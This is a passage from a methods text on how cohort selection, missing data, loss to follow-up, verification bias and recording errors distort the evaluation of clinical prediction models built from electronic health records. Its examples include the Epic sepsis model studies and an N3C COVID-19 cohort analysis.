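A model that predicts at hour 24 can reasonably require 24 hours in hospital, because staff know at the index time who is still there. It should not require a longer stay, because staff don't yet know who will remain. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) predicts death, long stays and mechanical ventilation in intensive care using MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston hospital database that Liu, Wang and Altman used. The inputs come from each patient's first 24 hours, but the cohort includes only patients with at least 30 hours of data.

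Hooman and colleagues took their selection steps from a benchmark published in 2020. They call the six-hour gap critical for preventing leakage of information about the outcome into the inputs. The gap is a sensible precaution, but it does not require excluding patients who die or leave between hours 24 and 30. Those patients are still in the unit at hour 24, and a model in clinical use would make a prediction for each of them. Researchers probably keep the exclusion because a shared cohort lets them compare their models on the same patients.

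Hooman and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.00 for predicting stays of at least seven days. One day of data should not allow a perfect ranking, so later information may have reached the model by another route despite the gap.

Suppose 1,000 patients are in an intensive care unit at hour 24. By hour 30, 30 have died and 120 have moved to a ward. Of the other 850, 70 die later in the unit. The 30-hour rule removes three in ten of the deaths and lowers the death rate from 10% to 8.2%. If the model flags 49 of the 70 later deaths, the published sensitivity will be 70%. What the unit sees depends on the 30 patients that nobody tested:

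- If the model flags 27 of them, because they were already visibly failing, its sensitivity in the unit is 76%.
- If it flags only 9, because they died suddenly, its sensitivity in the unit is 58%.

A minimum stay can make a model look better or worse, and developers who apply one cannot tell which. Lauritsen and colleagues excluded stays shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days, and they acknowledge that nobody could apply this rule to new patients. They justify it by saying that they did not plan to put the model into use. That is reasonable for comparing designs, but the resulting figures should not be used to predict how the model would perform on a ward.

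### Requiring complete follow-up

The New York researchers wanted their 2017 admissions to resemble real use, so they left in readmissions, short histories and early deaths. They still kept only 17,868 of that year's 29,382 admissions. They dropped the other 39% because the hospital had lost track of those patients within a year and did not know whether they had died. They saw no way to keep these patients without introducing another bias.

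Nobody can know at admission which patients will be lost to follow-up. Requiring a known outcome tends to keep sicker patients, because somebody with heart failure may return every month, while a young person with a broken leg may never need the hospital again. Over the five years, 8.5% of admissions had a recorded death or hospice discharge within a year. If 2017 was typical, that is about 2,500 of its 29,382 admissions, or 14% of the 17,868 that remained. A higher share of deaths by itself raises the area under the precision-recall curve, so 56.5% is probably too high a forecast for all 29,382. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both were tested on the same patients.

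Developers can recover some of the missing outcomes by linking their records to a death register. They can also use survival analysis, which counts each patient up to the last contact instead of discarding them, or give extra weight to the patients they did follow, as in the weighting formula for selection. Survival analysis and weighting both assume that patients lost to follow-up had the same risk as similar patients who stayed, which is doubtful if some of them moved away to be cared for by relatives.

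### Sepsis alerts and what doctors already suspect

Some models make a new prediction every few minutes, so every patient has many index times and the developers must decide which ones to count. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to many American hospitals, released such a model for sepsis in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital.

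In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's own tests and a pooled AUROC of 0.65 in external evaluations.

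Part of the disagreement was about when sepsis began. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began. Without a reliable onset time, scores calculated after the diagnosis can count as predictions.

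In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the moment of prediction matters. They took the highest score up to a cut-off in each of 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
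| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order that suggested doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (which look for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, a doctor had placed at least one of them before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. The formal criteria also lag behind doctors' judgment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the official onset.

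An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance, but the model's reliance on doctors' actions doesn't explain all of the fall from 0.62. An earlier cut-off also leaves less data. Patients had a median of 22 orders on record when doctors first acted and 79 when they met the criteria. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so much of the first model's drop reflects how hard early prediction is. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients.

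Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built on a different algorithm that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Three evaluations of it appeared in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters in four American health systems where the model was live. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently, with no scores shown to staff, on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also ran it silently, on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston.

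| | AUROC per stay | AUROC before doctors acted | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.75 before a lactate order; no fall before cultures or antibiotics | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | Not tested | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The second version is clearly better. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the second kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors acted. Live alerts could have inflated these results by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that define sepsis in the study, but the silent tests gave similar figures per stay, so this was probably not the main reason for the improvement. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations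 were still using the first version.

The definition of sepsis itself still depends on what doctors do. Under the criteria that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, even though it would have been more useful than an alert for a patient whose sepsis doctors had already noticed.

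Wong and colleagues also had to exclude some patients with sepsis. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count had no valid score. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The researchers set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. Counting the excluded patients as missed lowers that figure to 42% at Michigan, which had the highest share of exclusions, and to between 48% and 54% elsewhere.

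The last column of the table above shows that the choice of index time still matters a great deal. Per-stay figures use one score for each patient. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians could not identify those eight hours in advance, because they don't know when sepsis will begin. This method also leaves out false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. When Tuttle and colleagues scored the predictions hour by hour instead, positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or from six false alerts for every true one to 24.

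Per-stay scoring can make a model look better or worse than it is. At Tufts, patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, so there was little time for a false alarm. In the German intensive care data, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports that long stays gave patients without sepsis more chances of a high score, and that matching the lengths of stay raised the per-stay AUROC by 0.08. The same effect may have pushed the first Epic model's AUROC below 0.5 in the test by Kamran and colleagues. With a score every 20 minutes, a patient who met the sepsis criteria after the median five hours had about 15 scores, while a patient without sepsis had about 258 over a median stay of 86 hours.

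The 0.62 at Tufts is much lower than the other per-prediction figures, possibly because of differences in method. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. They also used the general version of the model, while the other two teams used versions fitted to local records. Their result fell to 0.53 when they simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the burden on staff. An early false alarm could then block a later, correct one.

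### Building a cohort forwards

Developers can avoid all three breaches by working in the order that events reach the clinic. The steps below use the intensive care example from the start of this section.

1. Choose a trigger that staff can observe, such as the 24th hour after admission or each time a nurse records vital signs. This sets the index time.
2. List every occurrence of the trigger in the study period, with one row for each. A patient with four admissions that reach hour 24 has four rows, and a patient who dies at hour 26 has one.
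3. Apply the eligibility criteria to each row using only earlier information. To check this, delete everything recorded after the index time and run the selection again. If any row appears or disappears, a criterion is looking ahead. A 30-hour minimum stay fails this check at once.
4. Build the inputs from results that had reached the record by the index time.
5. Set the gap and the horizon, and give every row an outcome. A patient who moves to intensive care at 10:00 on Tuesday, during the gap, stays in the cohort. The developers can count the transfer as an outcome or report such patients separately, but they should decide before they see the results. They also need a rule for patients who die on the ward without a transfer.
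6. Trace the outcome of every row, through outside registers if necessary. Keep the rows with unknown outcomes, report how many there are, and show how the results change under different assumptions about them.
7. Split the data by patient and by date, with the test period last. Leave a buffer between the periods at least as long as the horizon. In the New York study, the 2017 admissions followed directly after the 2016 ones, although the one-year outcomes of the 2016 patients were not complete until the end of 2017.
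8. If the model makes repeated predictions, score all of them, including those that a silencing rule would hide. Then repeat the analysis with only the predictions made before a doctor first acted, and report the number of false alerts for each true one.

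## Excluding patients with missing data

A cohort built in this order will still have missing data. Some patients never had the blood test that the model uses, some admissions have a date but no time, and some patients never had the examination needed to confirm or rule out the diagnosis. The simplest response is to exclude every patient with missing data, which statisticians call complete-case analysis.

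Studies routinely exclude patients with missing data. Fernández Alba, Castillo Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal External Validation of a Customized Fetal Body Mass Index Percentile Model*, tested a formula for identifying undernourished and overnourished newborns at a Spanish hospital. They excluded 1,047 of 5,488 births, 744 of them because the mother's details were incomplete. The accuracy they report therefore applies to mothers with complete records. The formula uses the mother's height, weight and age, so the hospital also could not apply it to future mothers whose records lacked these details.

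### Why values are missing

A laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. Ellen and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 37 million emergency department visits in which men had 9% higher odds than women of being tested for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. In the same analysis, Hispanic patients had 8% lower odds of being tested than white patients.

Some patients receive care at several hospitals, each of which holds only part of their history. This is more common among people with low incomes or greater social needs. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* suggests including only patients who get their primary care from the organisation that keeps the records. The records are then more complete, but the paper acknowledges that selecting for complete data tends to pick less healthy people.

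Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the records of 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic. Anaesthetists grade patients by their general health, with class 1 meaning healthy and class 4 meaning a severe illness that threatens life. Class 4 patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as class 1 patients, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A rule that requires several sets of blood results would keep most of the sickest patients and few of the healthy ones.

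Severe illness can also cause gaps in the record. Nurses weigh most patients on admission, but a patient too ill to stand may go days without a recorded weight. Staff treating an emergency may not enter the time of arrival.

The reason a field is blank is often unknown. In *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, 29.7% of the diagnosed patients had no prescription for their condition on record. Each patient either had no treatment or had it recorded by another provider, and nobody can tell which from the database alone.

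For these reasons, requiring complete data also affects which kinds of patients stay in the cohort. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 common filters, one at a time, to four databases covering about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, requiring one recorded diagnosis kept 41% of patients, and requiring one recorded medication kept 33%. Sixteen of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients there.

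With millions of patients, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so the count of 16 does not show how large the differences were. The comparison also leaves out the group that the exclusions reduced the most, patients of unknown race, who made up 36% of the Cedars-Sinai database and 60% of Columbia University's. Many of them probably visited too rarely for anyone to ask their race.

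### Three types of missingness

Statisticians classify gaps by what the chance of a gap depends on.

A value is missing completely at random if every patient is equally likely to lack it. For example, a laboratory analyser breaks down for a day, and everyone whose blood arrived that day has no HbA1c result. Deleting these patients makes the cohort smaller but doesn't change its mix of patients, apart from chance differences.

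A value is missing at random if, among patients with the same recorded data, the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value:

P(gap, given the recorded data and the missing value) = P(gap, given the recorded data)

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps can be very uneven. Suppose younger adults with diabetes often skip their blood test. Of 500 patients under 50, only 250 have an HbA1c result, and these average 9%. Of 500 older patients, 450 have a result, and these average 7%. The average of the available results is 7.7%, but the true average for all 1,000 patients is 8%. Because age is recorded, the developers can correct the error by weighting each age group by its share of all patients, or by filling each gap with a value typical of the patient's age. Both corrections assume that, within each age group, patients who skipped the test have the same average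 HbA1c as those who took it.

A value is missing not at random if the chance that it is missing still depends on the value itself after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, patients who are too ill to stand on the scales have often lost weight, so their missing weights tend to be lower than the recorded weights of patients with otherwise similar records. Filling the gaps with typical weights would overestimate these patients' weights.

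If nurses also recorded a frailty score that captured the difference, the same gaps would be missing at random. The type therefore depends on what else the hospital records. No test on the data can distinguish the last two types, because it would need the missing values. Developers have to argue for one or the other from what they know about the clinic.

As with other kinds of selection, excluding patients with missing data leaves the predicted risks correct if the chance that a value is missing depends only on the model's inputs. This holds even if the chance depends on the missing input itself. For example, if people with a very high HbA1c avoid the blood test, a model can still learn the risk at each HbA1c level from the remaining patients, although few of them are at the top of the range.

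### Showing how each exclusion changes the mix

Ellen and colleagues wrote Equiflow, a free Python package, to make these changes visible. It draws the usual flow diagram and adds the distribution of age, sex, ethnicity or any other chosen variable at each step. It shows missing values as a separate category.

In the first case study, a hypothetical team wants to know whether raised troponin is linked to death in intensive care patients with sepsis and no known heart disease. The team uses records from eICU, a database of intensive care stays at more than 200 American hospitals.

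| | All intensive care patients | No known heart disease | Sepsis | Troponin result available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 126,750 | 117,489 | 17,161 | 1,094 |
| Mean age | 62.8 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| Mean severity score (APACHE IV) | 57.3 | 56.2 | 69.0 | 76.3 |
| White | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| Black | 11.6% | 11.3% | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The troponin requirement removed 94% of the sepsis patients, and those who remained were older, sicker and more often white.

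Equiflow measures each change with the standardised mean difference (SMD), which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

SMD = (mean₁ − mean₂) ÷ √((s₁² + s₂²) ÷ 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two cohorts. In the last step the standard deviation of age fell from 15.5 to 13.2 years, so the SMD is 4.5 ÷ 14.4, or 0.31. For a yes-or-no characteristic, each cohort's proportion p replaces its mean, and p(1 − p) replaces its variance. The fall in the Hispanic share gives an SMD of 0.19.

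Ellen and colleagues suggest that an SMD above 0.1 in either direction may be a meaningful change. They borrowed the threshold from research that weights patients to make treatment groups comparable, and advise readers to interpret it in context. Selecting the sepsis patients raised the mean severity score by half a standard deviation, as expected, because sepsis is a severe illness. Any change in age or ethnicity caused by the troponin requirement, however, was unintended.

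The right remedy depends on why the cohort changed. Only 11 of the 666 Hispanic sepsis patients (1.7%) had a troponin result, compared with 933 of the 13,387 white patients (7.0%). This fourfold gap is far larger than the 8% difference in odds found in emergency departments, so doctors' decisions about individual patients probably explain little of it. Some hospitals may have supplied almost no troponin results to the database, and Hispanic patients may have been concentrated in those hospitals. If so, the team could restrict the study to hospitals that reported troponin and state that restriction, which would give a clearer target population than 1,094 scattered patients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* uses the term "systematically missing" for a variable that is absent for a whole hospital, and recommends that researchers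 report whether they considered filling it in.

A small SMD can also be falsely reassuring. The second Equiflow case study starts with 94,458 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, and keeps only each patient's first, which leaves 65,366. It then excludes 4,006 patients who had no creatinine result (a blood marker of kidney function) or who stayed less than 12 hours. The SMD for death in the unit is only 0.03 for this last step.

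Yet the step removed 743 of the 4,881 deaths. Of the excluded patients, 18.5% died in the unit, compared with 6.7% of those who remained. The SMD looks small because it compares the cohort before the step with the cohort after it, which keeps 94% of the patients. Comparing the excluded patients with the remaining ones gives an SMD of 0.36. This comparison is more useful for a model that predicts death.

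### Sixty-four cohorts from one database

Flow diagrams describe the cohort that developers chose, but not what results a different rule would have given. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria* (Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) tested different rules. The study started with about 22 million patients from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which pools records from more than 70 American institutions. The researchers used data from the first 48 hours in hospital to predict whether adults with COVID-19 would die there. They identified six choices that a careful researcher could make either way.

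| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Who has COVID-19 | Laboratory test | Diagnosis codes |
| What counts as a hospital stay | Text search of visit types | N3C's own variable |
| Earliest positive test that counts | 7 days before the stay | 10 days before the stay |
| Admission time | Only records with an exact time | All records |
| Identifier of the care provider | Only records that have one | All records |
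| Identifier of the location | Only records that have one | All records |

The first four choices give 16 cohorts and all six give 64. The last three choices are about missing data. Haghighathoseini and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each cohort and tested them on every cohort in the same set, which makes 256 pairs of training and test cohorts for the 16 and 4,096 for the 64. They assigned each patient to training or testing by a fixed rule based on the patient's identifier, so no patient could be in the training part of one cohort and the test part of another. They also kept the models' settings the same throughout.

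The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the pairs. The last four columns break down the 64 cohorts by race and ethnicity.

| Model | 16 cohorts | 64 cohorts | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.70–0.77 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.70–0.84 | 0.66–0.78 | 0.68–0.86 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.66–0.93 | 0.70–0.91 |
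| Gradient boosting | 0.63–0.86 | 0.59–0.78 | 0.61–0.90 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.50–0.97 | 0.62–0.93 |

Random forests and gradient boosting both combine many decision trees. Gradient boosting scored from 0.63 to 0.86 across the first 16 cohorts, although the question and the database were the same. Logistic regression, the simplest of the three methods, varied much less. The gradient boosting model made unusually large corrections with each new tree (a learning rate of 0.5), which may have made it less stable.

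The ranges are hard to reconcile. The 64 cohorts should include the original 16, so their highest AUROC should be at least as high, but it drops from 0.86 to 0.78 for gradient boosting and from 0.84 to 0.78 for random forests. On the 16 cohorts, gradient boosting reaches 0.86 for all patients but at most 0.77 for men or women separately, which is implausible unless sex strongly predicts death. The table is good evidence that the choice of cohort matters, but the exact figures are uncertain.

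To find out which choices mattered most, Haghighathoseini and colleagues fitted decision trees that used the choices to predict which model came first, the AUROC, and how far each model fell behind the best one. For the 16 cohorts, the admission-time rule was important in all three analyses and ranked as the most influential choice. For the 64 cohorts, both that rule and requiring a provider identifier mattered. The ranking also varied by model and demographic group. Rankings do not show how much a rule changes the AUROC, and the researchers warn that they can be unstable and do not prove causation.

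The admission-time rule probably matters because it changes both the patients and the inputs. If developers keep records without an exact admission time, they have to estimate the 48-hour window from dates, usually from midnight to midnight. A patient who arrives at 23:00 on Monday then has 25 hours of data by the end of Tuesday, while one who arrives at 01:00 on Monday has 47. If developers drop those records, they may lose every patient from hospitals that supply only dates.

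The study has no confidence intervals. Haghighathoseini and colleagues argue that a dataset of this size has high statistical power, and that resampling was not feasible in N3C's computing environment. The second argument is weak because DeLong's method, a standard formula, gives a confidence interval for an AUROC without resampling. The first is reasonable for whole cohorts but not for small groups, because the precision of an AUROC depends heavily on the number of deaths. For Asian patients, nobody can tell how much of the AUROC range from 0.50 to 0.97 comes from the cohort rules and how much from chance. Some cohorts had no Native Hawaiian or multiracial patients to train or test on, and the AUROC of zero reported for them means only that there were no data.

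Developers can use the same approach on a smaller scale. An eye-screening team with three debatable exclusion rules could run the analysis under all eight combinations and publish the range of results next to the main result.

### When the diagnosis is missing

The reference standard can also be missing. In the eye example, 1,000 eligible patients had no agreed diagnosis. The gap is more systematic when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients flagged by an earlier test. Few people with a normal scan have a biopsy, for example, because biopsies are invasive. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) uses a heart scan dataset in which only 471 of 2,688 patients had coronary angiography, the X-ray of the heart's arteries that confirms the disease.

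If researchers calculate accuracy only from patients who had the definitive test, the result has partial verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people screened for cancer by a scan.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 100 | 400 |
| Biopsied | 75 | 40 |
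| Cancer found | 50 | 5 |
| Share of biopsies that found cancer | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| Estimated cancers among all screened | 66.7 | 50 |
| Estimated people without cancer | 33.3 | 350 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan flagged 50 of 55 cancers and cleared 35 of 60 people without cancer, giving a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. The 91% is too high because most people whose cancers the scan missed never had a biopsy and were left out of the calculation.

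The usual correction, devised by the statisticians Begg and Greenes, applies the biopsy results in each column to everyone in that column, as the last two rows do. Sensitivity becomes 66.7 ÷ (66.7 + 50), or 57%, and specificity becomes 350 ÷ (350 + 33.3), or 91%. The scan turns out to be poor at finding cancer and good at clearing healthy people, the reverse of the uncorrected result. In general form:

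sensitivity = P(T+) × P(D, given T+) ÷ [P(T+) × P(D, given T+) + P(T−) × P(D, given T−)]

T+ and T− are positive and negative test results, and D is the disease. Researchers estimate the probability of each test result from everyone screened, and the probability of disease given each result from the biopsied patients only. This is the same idea as inverse-probability weighting, where each biopsied person with an abnormal scan counts for 1.33 people and each one with a normal scan counts for 10. The positive predictive value stays at 67% after the correction because it uses only people with abnormal scans.

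The correction for verification bias can be large in real data. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, apply several methods to an old study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy. The Begg and Greenes method lowers the estimated sensitivity from 78.8% to 29.2%. In a liver scan study where more than half of the 650 patients had the definitive test, the estimate falls only from 89.5% to 83.6%.

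The method assumes that the diagnosis is missing at random, meaning that among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who did not. But people with a normal scan usually have a biopsy for a reason. Suppose doctors chose the 40 in the example because they had felt a lump, and only 2% of the other 360 had cancer. The scan would then have missed about 12 cancers, not the estimated 50, and its true sensitivity would be about 85%, much higher than the corrected figure.

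This problem affects most tests of machine learning models on stored images. The model did not exist when the doctors decided whom to biopsy, so its output cannot have determined who has a diagnosis. The doctors relied on what they saw in the image and the patient, which a correction based only on the model's output would leave out. Developers would also need to adjust for the original radiologist's report and the patient's symptoms.

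The correction is also unstable when the data include few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 people in which the test had a true AUROC of 0.75 and 10% of people, mostly those with high test results, had the definitive test. In 95% of the runs, the corrected AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.86. That is about as imprecise as a study of 100 people who all have the definitive test.

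Verification bias cannot be corrected if nobody with a negative result has the definitive test. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study that came close to this. The study gave 403 men a blood test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged something on his MRI scan. The estimate for the other 220 therefore depended on one unusual man. Day and colleagues recommend giving the definitive test to a random sample of people with negative results.

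*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to validate algorithms that search patient records for a disease. Reviewers read the full charts of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest. If they read m of the N unflagged charts and find c missed cases, the estimated number of missed cases among all unflagged patients is c × N ÷ m. Because the researchers draw the sample themselves, they do not need to assume that the disease status of unreviewed patients is missing at random.

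The design also lets researchers decide in advance how many charts to review. Suppose all 100 flagged people in the cancer example had a biopsy, which found 67 cancers, and the scan missed cancer in 12.5% of the other 400. Under the formulas of Tang and colleagues, the 95% margin of error on the sensitivity would be about 19 percentage points with a random sample of 40 unflagged people and about 8 with a sample of 160. Tang and colleagues planned reviews of 125 to 175 unflagged charts for an algorithm that looks for recurrent breast cancer in 3,336 patients. Reading more charts from patients with higher predicted risks made the estimate more precise only when the missed cases were concentrated among those patients.

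Researchers can easily justify reading the charts of a random sample of patients, but biopsies of a random sample are much harder to justify. Researchers often use a second, less invasive reference standard for people with negative results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had angiography. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of signs of a clot during follow-up. Using a second standard keeps everyone in the analysis, but if it misses some disease, the test looks better than it is at both finding disease and ruling it out.

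### Alternatives to deletion

When an input is missing, developers can fill in a value, add an input that marks it as missing, or use a model that does not need it. They also have to decide what the product does when a new patient has the same gap. The eye-screening developers dropped 400 patients without an HbA1c result and reported that the model gives an answer for 91% of patients, which is 6,000 of the remaining 6,600. If the product gives no answer for patients without an HbA1c result in the clinic, it answers for 6,000 of all 7,000, or 86%.

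| Method | During development | For a new patient with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The patient leaves the cohort | No answer |
| Multiple imputation using the outcome | Several filled-in copies of the data | Impossible in this form, because the outcome is unknown |
| Single imputation by regression | One value, predicted from the other inputs | The same formula works |
| Missingness indicator | An extra yes-or-no input marks each gap | Works if values go missing for the same reasons as before |
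| Model that accepts gaps | The model learns how to treat a blank | Works under the same condition |
| Second model without the input | Developers fit and test two models | Works, often with lower accuracy |

The step-by-step guide *Developing clinical prediction models* describes multiple imputation as the usual recommendation for handling missing data during model development. Developers use a statistical model to predict each missing value from the rest of the record, with some random variation, and repeat this to make several complete copies of the data. They then fit their prediction model to each copy and combine the results. The differences between copies reflect the uncertainty about the missing values.

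The model used to fill in missing values normally includes the outcome, because the filled-in values would otherwise be too weakly related to it. *Diabetes after pregnancy*, the protocol for a model that predicts diabetes in the five years after a pregnancy, follows this approach, using ten filled-in copies of the data and dropping any input that is missing in more than 40% of women. It also states that the finished tool will have to fill in missing values before the outcome is known.

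Developers therefore need a second method for filling in missing values that uses only what the clinic has at the index time, and they should use it on the test set. If they use the outcome to fill in the test set, the filled values will contain information about the outcome, and the model will look more accurate than it will be in use. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* likewise advises planning for development, validation and deployment together.

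Single imputation by regression is easier to use in the clinic. In the eye example, a stored formula could estimate HbA1c from the patient's age, years since diagnosis and current drugs. *Developing clinical prediction models* cites evidence that this can perform well, although multiple imputation tends to be more stable. A cruder method is to fill every gap in a variable with the same typical value. In the N3C study, Haghighathoseini and colleagues used the most frequent value in the training data. A clinic could easily do the same, but the typical value comes from patients whom doctors chose to test, so a healthy untested patient may get a sick patient's value.

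A missing value can itself be informative. For example, a patient with no recent HbA1c result may have stopped seeing a doctor, which makes untreated eye damage more likely. A missingness indicator lets the model use this information. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* shows with synthetic data that the benefit depends on values going missing in practice the same way they did during development. Doctors may keep ordering tests as before if the model runs unseen inside the record system, but if it is a printed score chart that lists cholesterol as an input, they will probably start measuring cholesterol in every patient, and a missing result will no longer carry the same information.

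Adding missing indicators may also bring little gain. In a simulation based on records of falls in older adults, *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* reports no overall improvement from them. This was not a strong test, because the imputation filled in 45% to 60% of the yes-or-no values incorrectly.

Some tree-based models accept blanks directly. At each split, for example "HbA1c above 9%", training sends patients without a value down whichever branch fits the training data better. The model's predictions then depend on why values are missing, as they do with a missing-value indicator. If the eye clinic introduced a finger-prick HbA1c test for everyone, what the model had learned about blanks would become useless, whereas a regression formula for filling gaps would no longer be needed.

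A second model that doesn't use the input avoids the need to guess missing values, as with the version of the kidney failure equation that omits the urine test. Developers should train this second model on all patients, including those for whom the input was recorded, and report its accuracy separately.

Whichever method the developers choose, they should include patients with missing values in the test set, fill in those values exactly as the product will, and report the results for those patients separately. They can also check how much the model's decisions depend on the assumption that values are missing at random. In the eye example, they could raise every filled-in HbA1c by one percentage point, then by two, and count how many referral decisions change. If hardly any change, the reason the values are missing matters little for this model.

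## Extreme values and recording errors

Some recorded values are wrong, and some that look wrong are true. Suppose an intensive care unit has a column of blood glucose results in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the American unit. Most lie between 80 and 250, but three patients have very different values:

- One has 1,200. Glucose can reach this level when a person with diabetes becomes severely dehydrated, and it is a life-threatening emergency.
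- One has 12. Many countries report glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and 12 mmol/L is 216 mg/dL, so somebody probably entered the result in the wrong unit. A true 12 mg/dL would usually leave a patient unconscious.
- One has 999,999, the kind of number that software may store when a test has failed.

Deleting every value above 1,000 removes the placeholder and the sickest patient's result but keeps the 12. The table shows what the common methods do to each value.

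| Method | 12 (really 216) | 999,999 (no real result) | 1,200 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit check | Becomes 216 if the record shows the unit | No change | No change |
| Limits of physiological possibility, 1 to 1,500 | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Upper limit of three standard deviations above the mean, 337 | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Capping at 1,000 | Stays at 12 | Becomes 1,000 | Becomes 1,000 |
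| Setting values above 1,000 to missing | Stays at 12 | Missing | Missing |
| Dropping patients with a value above 1,000 | Patient stays | Patient lost | Patient lost |
| Comparison with other readings and related tests | Flagged | Flagged | Usually confirmed |

### Unit errors

Multiplying by 18 converts a glucose result from mmol/L to mg/dL, but the factor depends on the substance. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives 11.312 for creatinine. It also describes misspelt units and meaningless ones such as "??" and "77". *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* reports that units are missing or inconsistent in as many as 14% of laboratory records in some systems.

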